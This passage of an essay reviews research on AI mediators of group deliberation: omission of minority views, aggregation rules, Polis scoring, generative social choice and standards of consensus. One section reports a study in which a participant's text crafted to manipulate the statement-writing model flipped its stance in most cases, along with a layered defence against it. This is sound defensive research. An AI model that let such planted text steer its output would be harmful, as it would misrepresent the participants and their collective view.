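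Each kind of loss needs its own measurement. Researchers can find omissions by comparing the statement with every opinion that went into it. They have to find rewording by asking the people who gave a reason whether they still recognise it, and drift by asking people what they think before and after.

### What the summaries left out

In the largest study of omission, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. The questions included whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how people would change tipping. Eighteen language models then summarised samples of 10 to 300 opinions.

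The team could not ask people to check every summary against every opinion, so they trained a small model to predict people's ratings from an opinion and a summary. To train it, they recruited another 4,500 people, who each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary on several five-point scales, including how well it reflected their perspective. The small model's predictions correlated with people's real ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model the team tried. The small model's correlation is too weak to show whether a summary represents a particular person, but the model can reveal differences between large groups.

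To study minorities, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, the summaries were worse at representing people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On AI, the gap was about 0.02.

The team also used software to find unusual opinions. For tariffs, it grouped people by whether they expected a positive effect, a negative effect or neither, and picked out the tenth of each group whose answers least resembled the others'. These people shared their group's conclusion but had unusual reasons for it. One of them welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race and ethnicity. Across all ten questions, the summaries represented unusual opinions less well by 0.036 on average, compared with a gap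 of only 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

The gap is small but consistent. The judge's scale from 0 to 1 covers eight rating points, so a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, which included some of the strongest of 2025 and some tiny ones, so there is little reason to expect that greater ability alone will close it, though newer models may do better.

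It is harder to say whether the gap is unfair. A summary of 300 opinions must leave out most of the detail, and a reason given by one person deserves less space than a reason given by fifty. Zhu and colleagues show that unusual opinions do worse than common ones, but not that the gap is larger than the difference in numbers justifies. The judge may also underrate unusual opinions because its training data contained few of them.

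The participants who felt they were in the minority and those with unusual opinions were mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. One participant who felt in the minority had written only that it was too early to judge the tariffs without more data, a view many others shared. A mediator that asked people whether they were in the minority would therefore miss many people whose reasons a summary is likely to drop.

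Giving the models more opinions did not solve the problem. Their overall scores improved up to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The order of the opinions seems to matter less than some accounts suggest. When the team checked two models with 500 and 1,000 opinions, they found no consistent advantage for opinions near the beginning or the end, although the paper's abstract warns of bias from input order and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the warning.

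### Why the Habermas Machine can still give minorities their share

These results don't necessarily conflict with those for the Habermas Machine, whose statements gave minorities their share of the weight at first (0.29) and more after criticism (0.36). Those weights measure only which way a text leans. Suppose the parents' statement leans 30% of the way towards opposing the plan, matching the opponents' share, but mentions only the cost of the equipment. The creationist's reason would be missing, and a reader could detect that by comparing the text with her opinion but not from the weights.

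The two studies also define a minority differently. For Tessler and colleagues, it is the smaller side in a group of about five. For Zhu, it is the people with unusual opinions, many of whom were on the larger side. Group size matters too, because a 126-word statement can include something from each of five people but not from each of 300. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could object to a draft that ignored them, whereas the people whose opinions Zhu's models summarised could not reply.

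In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) sometimes withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the machine's predecessor without telling anyone. The people whose opinions were withheld agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but they rated its quality about as highly. A system could therefore get high quality ratings for statements that leave people out.

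Half a point is not much, though. Some of the excluded people probably had an ally in the group who made the same argument. The creationist has no ally among the parents, so leaving out her opinion would matter more.

### Reworded reasons and people who move

None of these studies measures rewording separately from omission. A low score from Zhu's judge could mean that the summary omitted an opinion or distorted it. A high score does not rule out distortion, since the judge could give credit for "some families value their traditions", which is at least loosely about the creationist's view.

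Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by showing strangers the group statement and several possible versions of the creationist's opinion, then asking which one she wrote. If she wrote "Genesis is accurate history" but most of them choose "the school should respect my culture", the statement has replaced her reason with one that the majority finds easier to accept. Researchers could also ask her to mark the sentence that reports her view and say what is wrong with it.

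Tests of whether AI-written statements keep minority views need a comparison with human writing, because people leave out minorities too. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built AI agents from the legislative records of Swiss lawmakers and had agents from the same party deliberate. The agents' statements covered more of the range of opinion inside the party than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. This shows that an AI system can report more disagreement than the people who usually speak for a group, although the comparison is an easy one because a press release is often meant to hide divisions.

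Of the ways minority views can be lost, Tessler and colleagues best measured drift, in which people in the minority move towards the majority view. They found drift even though their statements slightly favoured minorities. A mediator can therefore avoid omitting minority views while fewer people continue to hold them. If the creationist comes to agree with the others before the final draft, the mediator can leave Genesis out and still represent everyone.

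People sometimes have good reason to change their minds. One of the parents worried about cost might drop the objection after learning that a university will lend the equipment. Another might give in after seeing that seven people disagree. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Habermas Machine, that people's rankings of statements cannot show whether they took in each other's reasoning or the system merely found wording they could accept. Researchers could learn more by asking people why they changed their minds and checking whether their old objection had been answered.

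### When one participant steers the text

A minority can also gain too much influence. Gudiño-Rosero took opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments and replaced one person's contribution with a text designed to manipulate the model that writes the group statement. A classifier then labelled each resulting statement as supporting the policy, opposing it or taking no clear side.

With a small open model from Meta, the single slanted text changed the label in 57.9% of cases. Statements that had taken no clear side changed most easily. When the slanted text favoured the policy, 79% of these statements switched to supporting it, compared with 58% of statements that had opposed it. The other models in the study, also fairly small, showed the same weakness. So the danger is greatest in evenly split groups, where a neutral account of the disagreement matters most.

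The test covered only the drafting of a statement, and participants never voted on the results. The Habermas Machine is partly protected against manipulation because it writes many drafts and predicts how each person would rank them from that person's opinion alone. A manipulative participant could distort the drafts but not the other participants' predicted rankings, and the others could still reject the winning draft. A system that gives every opinion to a chatbot and publishes the answer lacks these protections.

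Gudiño-Rosero then built a defence in several layers. One model screened the opinions and deleted those that looked like manipulation. Another reduced each remaining opinion to a stance and a short list of reasons. Finally, Gudiño-Rosero trained the writing model to count the stances and apply majority rule before writing anything. These measures cut the share of altered statements to 20.2%, and the counting made the biggest difference. The measures also changed the stance of about 15% of statements when nobody had tried to manipulate the model.

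The defence makes it harder for one person to hijack the statement, but it might worsen the other losses. It checks that the text takes the majority's side, which the text can do without mentioning the minority. Gudiño-Rosero also acknowledges that reducing opinions to a structured summary can remove nuance. The creationist's paragraph about Genesis could reach the writing model as "opposes; religious reasons".

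### How the aggregation rule decides

Even if every opinion reaches the model intact, the aggregation rule can determine whether the minority gets anything it wants. Suppose five people rate three statements, X, Y and Z, from 1 to 9. Three people rate them 9, 5 and 1, and the other two rate them 1, 5 and 9.

| Statement | Each of the three | Each of the two | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
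| X | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | 1 |

X beats Y and Z by three votes to two, so a pairwise method such as the Schulze rule chooses X. X also has the highest average. But given the same opinions, a rule that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible chooses Y, because nobody rates Y below 5.

Pairwise voting and averaging can also pick different winners. If the three people had rated X at 6 instead of 9, its average would fall to 4.0 and Y would win on averages. X would still win every pairwise vote, however slightly the three preferred it. Averaging takes the strength of preferences into account, but it assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's. It also rewards exaggeration, since the three could make X win again by claiming to rate it at 9.

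Bakker and colleagues put these choices on a single scale. They used a family of welfare functions, which are formulas that turn individual ratings into one score for the group:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the n people's ratings, and α sets how much the formula penalises inequality between the ratings. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. At α = 1, the formula as written would divide by zero, so W is instead the nth root of the ratings' product. As α increases without limit, W approaches the lowest rating.

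Everyone rates Y at 5, so its score is 5 whatever α is. X scores 5.8 at α = 0, 4.84 at α = 0.5 and 3.74 at α = 1. Y scores higher once α exceeds about 0.42. No experiment can establish the right value of α, because choosing it is a moral judgement about how much a group should sacrifice for its least satisfied members.

Concentrating on the least satisfied person has its own drawback, because a single person who rejects every compromise can block the one that suits everybody else. For example, if one of the two people lowered their rating of Y to 1, all three statements would have a lowest rating of 1 and would tie under the rule.

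The choice of rule made little difference in practice. Bakker and colleagues had their system select statements that maximized the average, the product or the lowest of people's predicted ratings, then asked people to rate the results. No rule reliably beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. Statements chosen for the highest average even got higher ratings from the least satisfied person than statements chosen to protect that person.

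The team suggest that statements with a high average already tend to satisfy dissenters, so the rules often favour similar texts. Another likely reason is that the system chooses only from drafts that one model wrote from the same opinions. X, Y and Z are far apart, but sixteen drafts may all resemble Y, or all resemble X, and no rule can select the compromise if the model hasn't written it.

The rules also depend on predictions, so a rule meant to protect the least satisfied person protects whoever the model predicts will be least satisfied. These predictions can be less accurate for some people than for others. In a separate study using data from Brazil, Gudiño-Rosero found that language models predicted policy preferences more accurately for people who were younger, liberal or college-educated.

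### Requiring support from every group

Polis, an online platform that has informed ride-sharing policy in Taiwan, protects minorities differently. It groups people who vote alike, then scores each statement by multiplying together the groups' rates of agreement with it.

Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 76 supporters and scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 60% of each group support a second statement, it has only 60 supporters but ranks higher, because it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

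The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the full formula, which adds one to the number of people who agree and two to the number of votes so that a statement with very few votes does not get an extreme score. If all 100 people vote, this changes the two scores to about 0.20 and 0.35. The scoring method is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority" by letting a small group united against a statement keep the statement's score low, even if everyone else supports it.

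Multiplying the groups' rates of agreement does not always favour even support, however. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement supported by 60 people across a group of 70 and a group of 30. If 60% of each group supports it, the score is 0.36. If all 30 people in the smaller group support it but only 30 of the 70 do, the score rises to 0.43. Polis would then rank a statement that most of the larger group does not support above one that most of both groups support. Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest rate of agreement in any group, as Konya and colleagues did with Israelis and Palestinians, and would rank the evenly supported statement higher.

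A more serious problem is that the protection applies only to the groups the software finds. Suppose ten of 100 participants are creationists, and the votes divide mainly over taxes. The software might create two groups of 50 with five creationists in each. A statement that the ten reject and the other 90 support would then have 90% agreement in each group and score 0.81 before the small adjustment. If the software had put the creationists in their own group, the same statement would have scored zero.

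Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions instead of one. To score a statement, their method takes each of the other statements in turn, divides people into those who agree with it and those who don't, and checks how well the scored statement does on both sides. The final score is the average across all the divisions. If one of the other statements is "Genesis gives the true age of the Earth", that division will separate the creationists from everyone else. But if there are 50 other statements and only this one divides people that way, it contributes just a fiftieth of the average. A small minority would get real protection only if many statements separated it from everyone else.

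### Publishing several statements

A system can publish several texts that each represent different people, instead of looking for one that everybody can accept. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a process that does this and guarantees proportional representation.

Suppose 100 people are to receive five statements. The process assigns each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement. The guarantee, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, applies to any group of at least 20 people. If everyone in the group would rate the same possible statement at or above some level of approval, at least one of them must rate their assigned statement at or above that level too. More generally, with n people and k statements, each statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down, and the guarantee applies to any group of at least n/k people.

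The process builds the list one statement at a time. It searches for the statement that best satisfies 20 of the participants, as measured by the least satisfied of those 20. It then assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, removes them, and repeats the search with the rest.

Suppose 20 people would all rate some text at 6. When the process assigns the first of them to a statement, all 20 are still available, so it can find a text that 20 people would rate at 6 or higher. It always picks the best text by this measure, so everyone it assigns in that round, including that first person, must rate their statement at least 6. The 20 therefore can't all end up with statements they rate below 6.

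The proof assumes that the model can find the best text and predict ratings perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves an approximate version of the guarantee for models that make errors. This guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion, one of Fogelin's examples of a deep disagreement. They surveyed 100 Americans, used GPT-4o to produce five statements, and asked 100 other people to rate them. Three statements supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. The team then matched 20 raters to each statement to maximise the average rating, so nobody had to move towards anyone else's position. Of these 100 raters, 84 said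 that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

The team also looked for people whom the list represented poorly, by comparing it with five statements that GPT-4o had written directly from all the responses. The largest group with a shared complaint was five people who gave the top rating to a statement from the comparison list and rated their assigned statement lower. The statement they preferred called for making abortion a crime in all cases. The guarantee applies only to groups of 20 or more, so it did not cover them.

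More statements would protect smaller groups. For 100 people, ten statements would protect groups of ten, and 20 would protect groups of five. Protecting every individual would take 100 statements, so people could just read the original opinions instead.

The model also has to process enough people's views at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if the number of people it can write for at a time is even slightly below n/k, no process can guarantee proportional representation in every case, because a small group's favourite text can always look at least as good as the text a much larger group would share. They consider such cases contrived and show that random samples are very likely to be enough when opinions follow some pattern. But the result still raises a concern about plans that begin with many small groups, such as the one Tessler and colleagues propose.

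For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's. The organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement exposed a violation of the guarantee. A large enough minority could then show, without having to trust the model's predictions, that the model had overlooked it.

### Reasons that the majority does not recognise

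All these rules use only people's approval of whole statements and take no account of reasons. This matters little when the two sides accept each other's reasons but weigh them differently. A parent who supports the new lessons can see that expensive equipment is a drawback, and may be happy to endorse a text that mentions it.

Suppose instead that a draft gives the creationist's reason, "The school should not teach this, because Genesis shows that the Earth is young." She rates it 9 and the other nine parents rate it 1. It loses a pairwise vote and has a low average. It also fails under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, because that rule protects the other nine from her reason as well as protecting her from theirs. Polis would also give it a low score, since one group accepts it and the other doesn't. A rule that rewards agreement between groups will tend to filter out reasons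 that only one group recognises.

The same rules might serve her interests well. They could select "The school will tell parents in advance when it teaches the age of the Earth", which she and the others can all support. That statement would give her something she wants without mentioning why she wants it. This may be enough for some minorities, but she might object that the school is managing her disagreement without having heard it.

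Generative social choice comes closer to including her reason, because the majority doesn't have to approve every statement on the list. If creationists made up a fifth of the participants and wanted much the same text, one of five statements could contain exactly what they believe about Genesis. One parent in ten would be too small a share to qualify for a statement.

A text can also report a reason without endorsing it. All ten parents could agree that "one parent opposes the lessons because she regards Genesis as a reliable account of the Earth's history". But they may prefer a draft without that sentence, so the mediator's designers would have to require it however the parents vote.

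A mediator could draft a joint text for everyone's approval and a separate dissent that only the dissenters can approve. Courts have a similar practice, in which judges in the minority can publish a dissent in their own words and the majority has no vote on the wording. The creationist could then replace "values her traditions" with "believes Genesis is true". This would deal with the omission and rewording of minority views, and it would leave a record of her earlier view if she later changed her mind.

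It would not make the other parents give her reason any weight. They would read an accurate account of a belief they do not accept as evidence, and could then vote as they would have without it. A rule that went further and gave her a veto or a guaranteed concession would give her power over the decision, but it would not make the others any more convinced by what she says about Genesis.

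## What should count as success?

Suppose the ten parents end up with a joint text about warning families in advance and a separate dissent in which the creationist says that Genesis is true. Suppose also that nobody has changed their mind about the age of the Earth. Whether the mediator succeeded depends on what it was meant to achieve. Most experimenters have avoided that question by asking people how much they agree with a statement.

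### What two people share when both withdraw

Feldman thinks two people have resolved their disagreement if both suspend judgment. Henderson (2020) replies in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that this standard is too weak. Henderson builds on the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguishes two senses of "consensus" in *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (2012): the agreements the parties share when they begin to investigate a dispute, and the conclusion they may reach by investigating it.

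In Henderson's example, one person is certain of a claim *h* and another is certain of not-*h*. Each stops treating their own view as settled so that they can investigate without assuming the answer. They now have the same attitude to *h*, but the only thing they both accept about it is "*h* or not-*h*", which is uninformative. If both are also committed to another relevant claim, *g*, they can reason from it. Henderson calls the content they share their common ground, and calls an argument productive if it adds to that content in relevant ways, so two people who suspend judgment may still argue unproductively.

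Feldman can reply that the parties have still made progress, because they have learned that their old views depended on a principle they could not support. Henderson grants this but points out that people often want an agreement they can act on. For example, a school board can't write a syllabus when the only agreed claim is "*h* or not-*h*".

Henderson's distinction also explains why a bland consensus statement is uninformative. Such a statement, like "*h* or not-*h*", is compatible with every possible answer to the questions a group has to settle, including answers that nobody present favours. A statement is informative to the extent that it rules some of these answers out.

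Suppose the geologist and the creationist have three questions to settle about their local school. Will science lessons teach how geologists date rocks, and the age they get? Will exams require pupils to say that they believe the result? Will science lessons present Genesis as evidence about the age of the Earth? Each question has two answers, so there are eight possible policies. Here are two statements that a mediator might offer them:

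- "Our school should give every child an excellent science education while respecting the beliefs of all families."
- "Science lessons will teach how geologists date rocks and the age they get. Exams may ask pupils to explain the method, but not to say whether they believe the result. Lessons on religion, not science lessons, will cover Genesis."

The "excellent science education" statement is compatible with all eight policies. He can read it as support for radiometric dating and she can read it as support for teaching Genesis alongside, and in September they will find that they agreed on nothing. The statement about lessons and exams leaves only one policy. To accept it, she must give up Genesis in science lessons and he must give up any demand that pupils believe what they learn, but neither has to change their mind about the Earth. The sentence about explaining how scientists date rocks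 and treating religious pupils with respect, which they might also both endorse, leaves four policies, and only its first half rules any out.

The parties can also endorse a statement that looks informative but means something different to each of them, as "The Earth is very old" did. Experimenters can detect this by asking each person separately which policies or claims the statement rules out, then comparing the answers.

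A mediator that finds an agreement the parties already had but hadn't noticed has given them something useful, even though it hasn't narrowed their disagreement. Such agreements can go unnoticed because, as Henderson notes, people's most basic commitments may not be clear even to themselves, which makes them hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Agreeing about the Earth, or only about the school

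The most demanding standard is agreement on the issue itself. The geologist and the creationist would meet it if both believed that the Earth is billions of years old. They would not need a shared evidential standard, because the creationist could reach that belief by reinterpreting Genesis. But without a shared standard, their agreement would be partly luck, and a new finding could end it. Researchers can measure this by asking people, before and after mediation, what they believe and how much they trust the sources. Costello and colleagues measured belief in their experiments on conspiracy theories, and Tessler and colleagues measured positions on policy to test whether groups had become less divided.

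Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic political principles, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps for convenience and may abandon when that side grows stronger. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, repeat an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A Christian may support religious toleration because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, a Kantian because autonomy matters, and a follower of Mill because ideas should compete freely.

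This does not require a shared evidential standard, but Dryzek and Niemeyer doubt that it applies widely. Everyone in the example is a liberal of some kind. Waldron also suspected that people who accept toleration for different reasons will want different things in exactly the disputes where they need the principle. The Christian might object to any compulsory lesson that contradicts scripture, while Mill's follower might welcome the clash of ideas.

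To distinguish an overlapping consensus from a truce, experimenters could ask the creationist whether she would keep the agreement if people who shared her view won control of the school board, and ask the geologist the same about his side. Researchers studying AI mediation do not seem to have asked this.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a looser arrangement, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The statement about lessons and exams could be one. She might accept it because she doesn't want the state teaching her children religion in science lessons, and he might because Genesis isn't geology. Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders may have agreed in this way when they jointly demanded a ceasefire and the release of hostages, even if they disagreed about the history of the conflict.

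Rawls would presumably regard such an agreement as insecure, because no shared moral principle supports it. But Dryzek and Niemeyer report that, according to experienced mediators, these agreements take hard work but last. Still, people sometimes sign only because they fear something worse. In one of Dryzek and Niemeyer's examples, environmentalists accept "responsible development" because they expect the alternative to be irresponsible development. That phrase also rules out very little, so it could conceal a dispute about what counts as responsible. An experimenter who wants to measure this standard should therefore ask people to endorse a specific action and then explain why they endorse it.

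### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer's own proposal is meta-consensus, which lets people go on disagreeing about the answer. It comes in three kinds. Normative meta-consensus means people recognise each other's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently. Epistemic meta-consensus means they accept that the disputed beliefs are reasonable to hold. Preference meta-consensus means they agree on which options are acceptable and how the options relate to each other.

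Their most striking case is a dialogue that advised the state government of Colorado on HIV and AIDS. Between 60 and 70 people took part, including gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. They met with a human mediator every month, and later every week. One activist refused to continue unless the group treated AIDS as a matter of public health rather than a moral issue. The fundamentalists thought the issue was entirely moral, and that unless the group treated it that way, people would go on behaving in ways that endangered them.

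Everyone wanted fewer deaths from the beginning, but this did not end the deadlock. In Dryzek and Niemeyer's account, the group made progress once each side realised that it would not change the other's values. They agreed in writing that prevention had to suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". They then recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for the gay community, though each side still found one of these measures objectionable. Shortly afterwards, a conversation about whether being gay was a choice threatened to become a heated argument, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

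The recommendations were specific, so the agreement was not bland. It is good evidence that mediation can produce joint policy between sides with deep moral disagreements, although it is one case and part of the account comes from the mediator. The two sides had to recognise each other's values, but nothing in the account suggests that they disagreed about how HIV spreads, so they did not have to accept each other's sources of evidence.

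Epistemic meta-consensus is harder to reach when people reject each other's sources. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe residents who report illness near a polluted site, and epidemiologists whose studies do not confirm it. Each side could accept the other's evidence as credible, and they could work on precautions together. But *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) gives the American dispute over teaching evolution and creationism as a case where epistemic meta-consensus is absent. A geologist won't agree that a 6,000-year-old Earth is a reasonable belief in geology, and a creationist who follows the Answers in Genesis rule won't accept that contrary evidence could be valid. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that such opponents might still make progress by recognising that their conflict is partly about values. That could help them run a school, but they would still disagree about the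 age of the Earth.

A preference meta-consensus doesn't require a shared evidential standard, and it makes voting more reliable. Suppose everyone orders the school's options from no geology to a great deal of it, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Then majority votes can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

But whoever defines the line has some power over the result. Before Australia's vote on becoming a republic, opponents of the proposed model presented it as an elitist "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer think this led people to arrange the options from elitist to non-elitist. After deliberating, a group of citizens arranged them from republican to monarchist instead. An AI mediator that writes the list of options, or the summary that precedes it, could have the same kind of influence without anyone intending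 it.

### Whether people's reasons fit what they want

Niemeyer and Dryzek also developed a way to measure the results of deliberation, called intersubjective consistency. The more similarly two people see an issue, the more they should agree on what to do about it.

Niemeyer and Dryzek tested the idea on a citizens' jury that met for four days in 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in north-east Australia. Before and after the meeting, the 12 jurors sorted 42 statements about the road from "most agree" to "most disagree", and ranked five options that ranged from sealing the road to closing it. For each of the 66 pairs of jurors, Niemeyer and Dryzek calculated how similarly the two had sorted the statements and how similarly they had ranked the options. Before the jury met, these two similarities were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. Afterwards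 the correlation was 0.75.

Campaigners had told the public that soil from the road was destroying coral reefs, and that remote communities needed the road for access. After hearing the evidence, jurors largely rejected both claims. Their average agreement with the reef claim fell from 1.4 to −0.8 on a scale from −4 to 4. They became more concerned that the road would open the forest to development, and by the end, seven of the 12 had closing the road as their first choice. Before the hearings, no option had been the first choice of more than four jurors.

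It's an impressive change, but the jury was small and had no comparison group. The 66 pairs are also not independent, because every juror appears in 11 of them. And the jurors were able to abandon the claim about reefs because they accepted the evidence against it. A jury of geologists and creationists, who don't share standards of evidence, might hear four days of evidence about rocks without giving up any of their claims.

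A later version of the measure is the Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI. Participants typically rate 20 to 40 considerations and rank a few policies. As *The Deliberative Deficit* sets out, the researcher takes each pair of people, calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, and finds the difference between the two:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average size of this difference across all pairs)

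A score of 1 means that people's preferences differ exactly as much as their reasons do. Niemeyer, Veri, Dryzek and Bächtiger applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that scores rose in the vast majority. They rose most where organisers had first built the group in a way that encouraged deliberation.

The index doesn't require a shared evidential standard, because it doesn't measure whether anyone's reasons are good. But it can count a useful compromise as a failure. Suppose the correlation between the geologist's and the creationist's ratings of the considerations is −0.2, and the correlation between their rankings of school policies is −0.1. The difference is 0.1, so before mediation they score 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. A mediator then finds a policy they can both accept, and the correlation between their rankings rises to 0.7, though neither has changed their view of any consideration.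 The difference is now 0.9, so their score falls to −0.8.

Niemeyer and Dryzek accept this consequence. They say that intersubjective rationality in its purest form excludes incompletely theorized agreements, which they regard as workable but liable to break down when the issue changes. In some cases the problem may lie in the list of considerations. If the list included "People who disagree about Genesis still have to share a school", the geologist and the creationist might both come to rate that statement highly, as the people in Colorado in effect did. Their reasons would then have moved closer together along with their preferences.

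Niemeyer and Dryzek also acknowledge that their measure is weakest when people already agree. A group with nearly identical reasons and preferences can get a low score because the correlation then reflects mostly small, unsystematic differences.

AI research has so far mostly used the index to study the models themselves. *The Deliberative Deficit* reviews 1,980 runs in which five AI agents discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies. Their discussions were about as respectful and well justified as human ones, but their DRI scores improved only slightly, and mainly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. The agents began about a third as diverse as human groups, and their views moved further apart during deliberation, whereas people's views usually move closer together. *Triage against the Machine*, from the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau, describes another project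 that uses the index to test whether language models can reason as people do in deliberation.

These results are little evidence about people who use an AI mediator, but they are a reason not to judge a discussion only by how polite it is. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites research on human groups in which respectful, well-run discussions failed to improve people's reasoning. The index in Revel and colleagues' experiment with a reflection chatbot could have checked for this, because it scored how well people justified their claims as well as how well they respected each other's.

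Nobody appears to have measured the DRI of a group before and after an AI mediator worked with it. One obstacle is the work of writing considerations for every new topic, which *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) tries to automate. Someone would still have to check the generated list. If a model left out "Genesis is an accurate record" because few people say it, the creationist's ratings would not include the reason that explains her preferences.

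### Understanding the dispute and living with it

Henderson quotes Aikin as saying that people in a deep disagreement often make progress without getting any closer to resolving it, by seeing "the way the reasons in the debate hang together". For example, many young-Earth creationists believe that death entered the world through Adam's sin. If animals died and became fossils millions of years before people existed, these creationists would have to rethink much more than the age of the Earth. A geologist who learns this can see why dating another meteorite does so little to persuade them.

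Aikin and Robert Talisse add, in the textbook chapter *Deep Disagreements*, that argument can help people understand their own views and see their opponents as rational. They use the example of the neo-reactionary movement, whose writers reject liberal democracy and say that universities and the press have brainwashed nearly everyone. Some of these writers' opponents on the left say something similar about them. Aikin and Talisse point out that this doubt applies equally to whoever raises it, since people who believe in such widespread deception can't be sure they have escaped it. The argument ends in a stalemate, but both sides can see that the accusation of brainwashing gives neither an advantage.

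People may also improve their own standards. Almagro imagines two parties who each refine their epistemic standard after hearing the other's arguments. As a result, they argue better about a policy but still disagree. For example, the creationist might work out which passages of Genesis she reads as a chronology.

None of this requires a shared evidential standard. Researchers can test understanding by asking the creationist to predict how the geologist would respond to a new finding, and then asking the geologist whether the prediction was right. This is better than asking people whether they feel they understand each other, because a fluent summary can produce that feeling on its own. Revel and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own understanding. Rosenberg and colleagues' project on AI risk came closer to the prediction test, since each group could summarise the other's arguments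 well.

Finally, the parties might agree on fair terms for continuing to disagree. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask citizens to seek fair terms of cooperation for their own sake, and to give reasons their opponents could accept. Dryzek and Niemeyer think Gutmann and Thompson go too far when they work out what those reasons imply for particular disputes, such as abortion. A less demanding agreement would cover only procedure. For example, the school board would vote, the creationist could publish a dissent in her own words, and the board would review the syllabus again in three years.

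She and the geologist can accept these terms without agreeing about geology, but they do have to accept how the board makes decisions. Terms that refer to evidence, such as a rule that teachers should teach "whatever the evidence supports," would restart the original argument.

To measure success by this standard, researchers should ask people to accept the terms before they know who will win, and then see whether the losers keep to them and come back for the next review. Most mediation experiments are too short for this. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), a study of deliberation with automated support, does examine whether the judgments people formed in discussion influenced how they later voted.

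| Standard | Does it need a shared evidential standard? | How to measure it | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the issue | Usually, if the issue is factual | Beliefs and trust in sources, before and after | Costello and colleagues, on beliefs; Tessler and colleagues, on policy positions |
| Overlapping consensus | No | Moral reasons for the terms, and whether people would keep them if they gained power | No AI study found |
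| Incompletely theorized agreement | No | Endorsement of a specific action, and reasons for it | Konya and colleagues |
| Meta-consensus | For beliefs, at least partly; not for values or options | Whether people accept each other's values, beliefs and options as legitimate; the DRI | Dryzek and Niemeyer, on human groups; *The Deliberative Deficit*, on AI agents |
| Understanding how commitments fit together | No | Predicting an opponent's response to new evidence | Rosenberg and colleagues; Revel and colleagues, from self-reports |
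| Fair terms for continued disagreement | Not on the issue, but people must accept the procedure | Acceptance before the result, and compliance after it | No AI study found |

### What endorsement rewards

The table omits endorsement, the main measure in the Habermas Machine experiments, because participants could endorse a statement whether the mediation met several of these standards or none. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)* describes the machine's statements as "more palatable" than the human ones, which is a fair description of what a high rating shows.

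Statements that everyone accepts may be vague, because each informative clause is another chance for someone to object. Suppose each of five people has an 80% chance of accepting any informative clause, independently of the other people and clauses. The chance that all five accept a draft is then about 33% with one such clause (0.8⁵) and about 3.5% with three (0.8¹⁵). Everyone can accept a statement that rules nothing out, so a system that optimizes only for unanimous acceptance will tend to remove the clauses that make a statement useful.

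Real people aren't quite like this. Someone may accept a clause they dislike to get one they want, or mark down a platitude for being empty. The outside judges in the Habermas Machine experiments rated its statements as more informative than the human mediators', so vagueness doesn't explain why people preferred them. But the judges gave only an overall impression of informativeness, and nobody counted how many possible policies the statements ruled out.

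Length and fluency could raise ratings too. The machine's designers could control for length, but fluency is harder to separate from content. A person may prefer a polished paragraph to their own hurried one without learning anything from it.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* gives a more general reason not to rely on satisfaction, which is that users may prefer "validation to challenge, simplification to nuance, and agreement to productive disagreement". If so, the statement people like best could be the one that has helped them least. This is an argument about what may happen, not a finding, but it is a good reason to collect other measures too.

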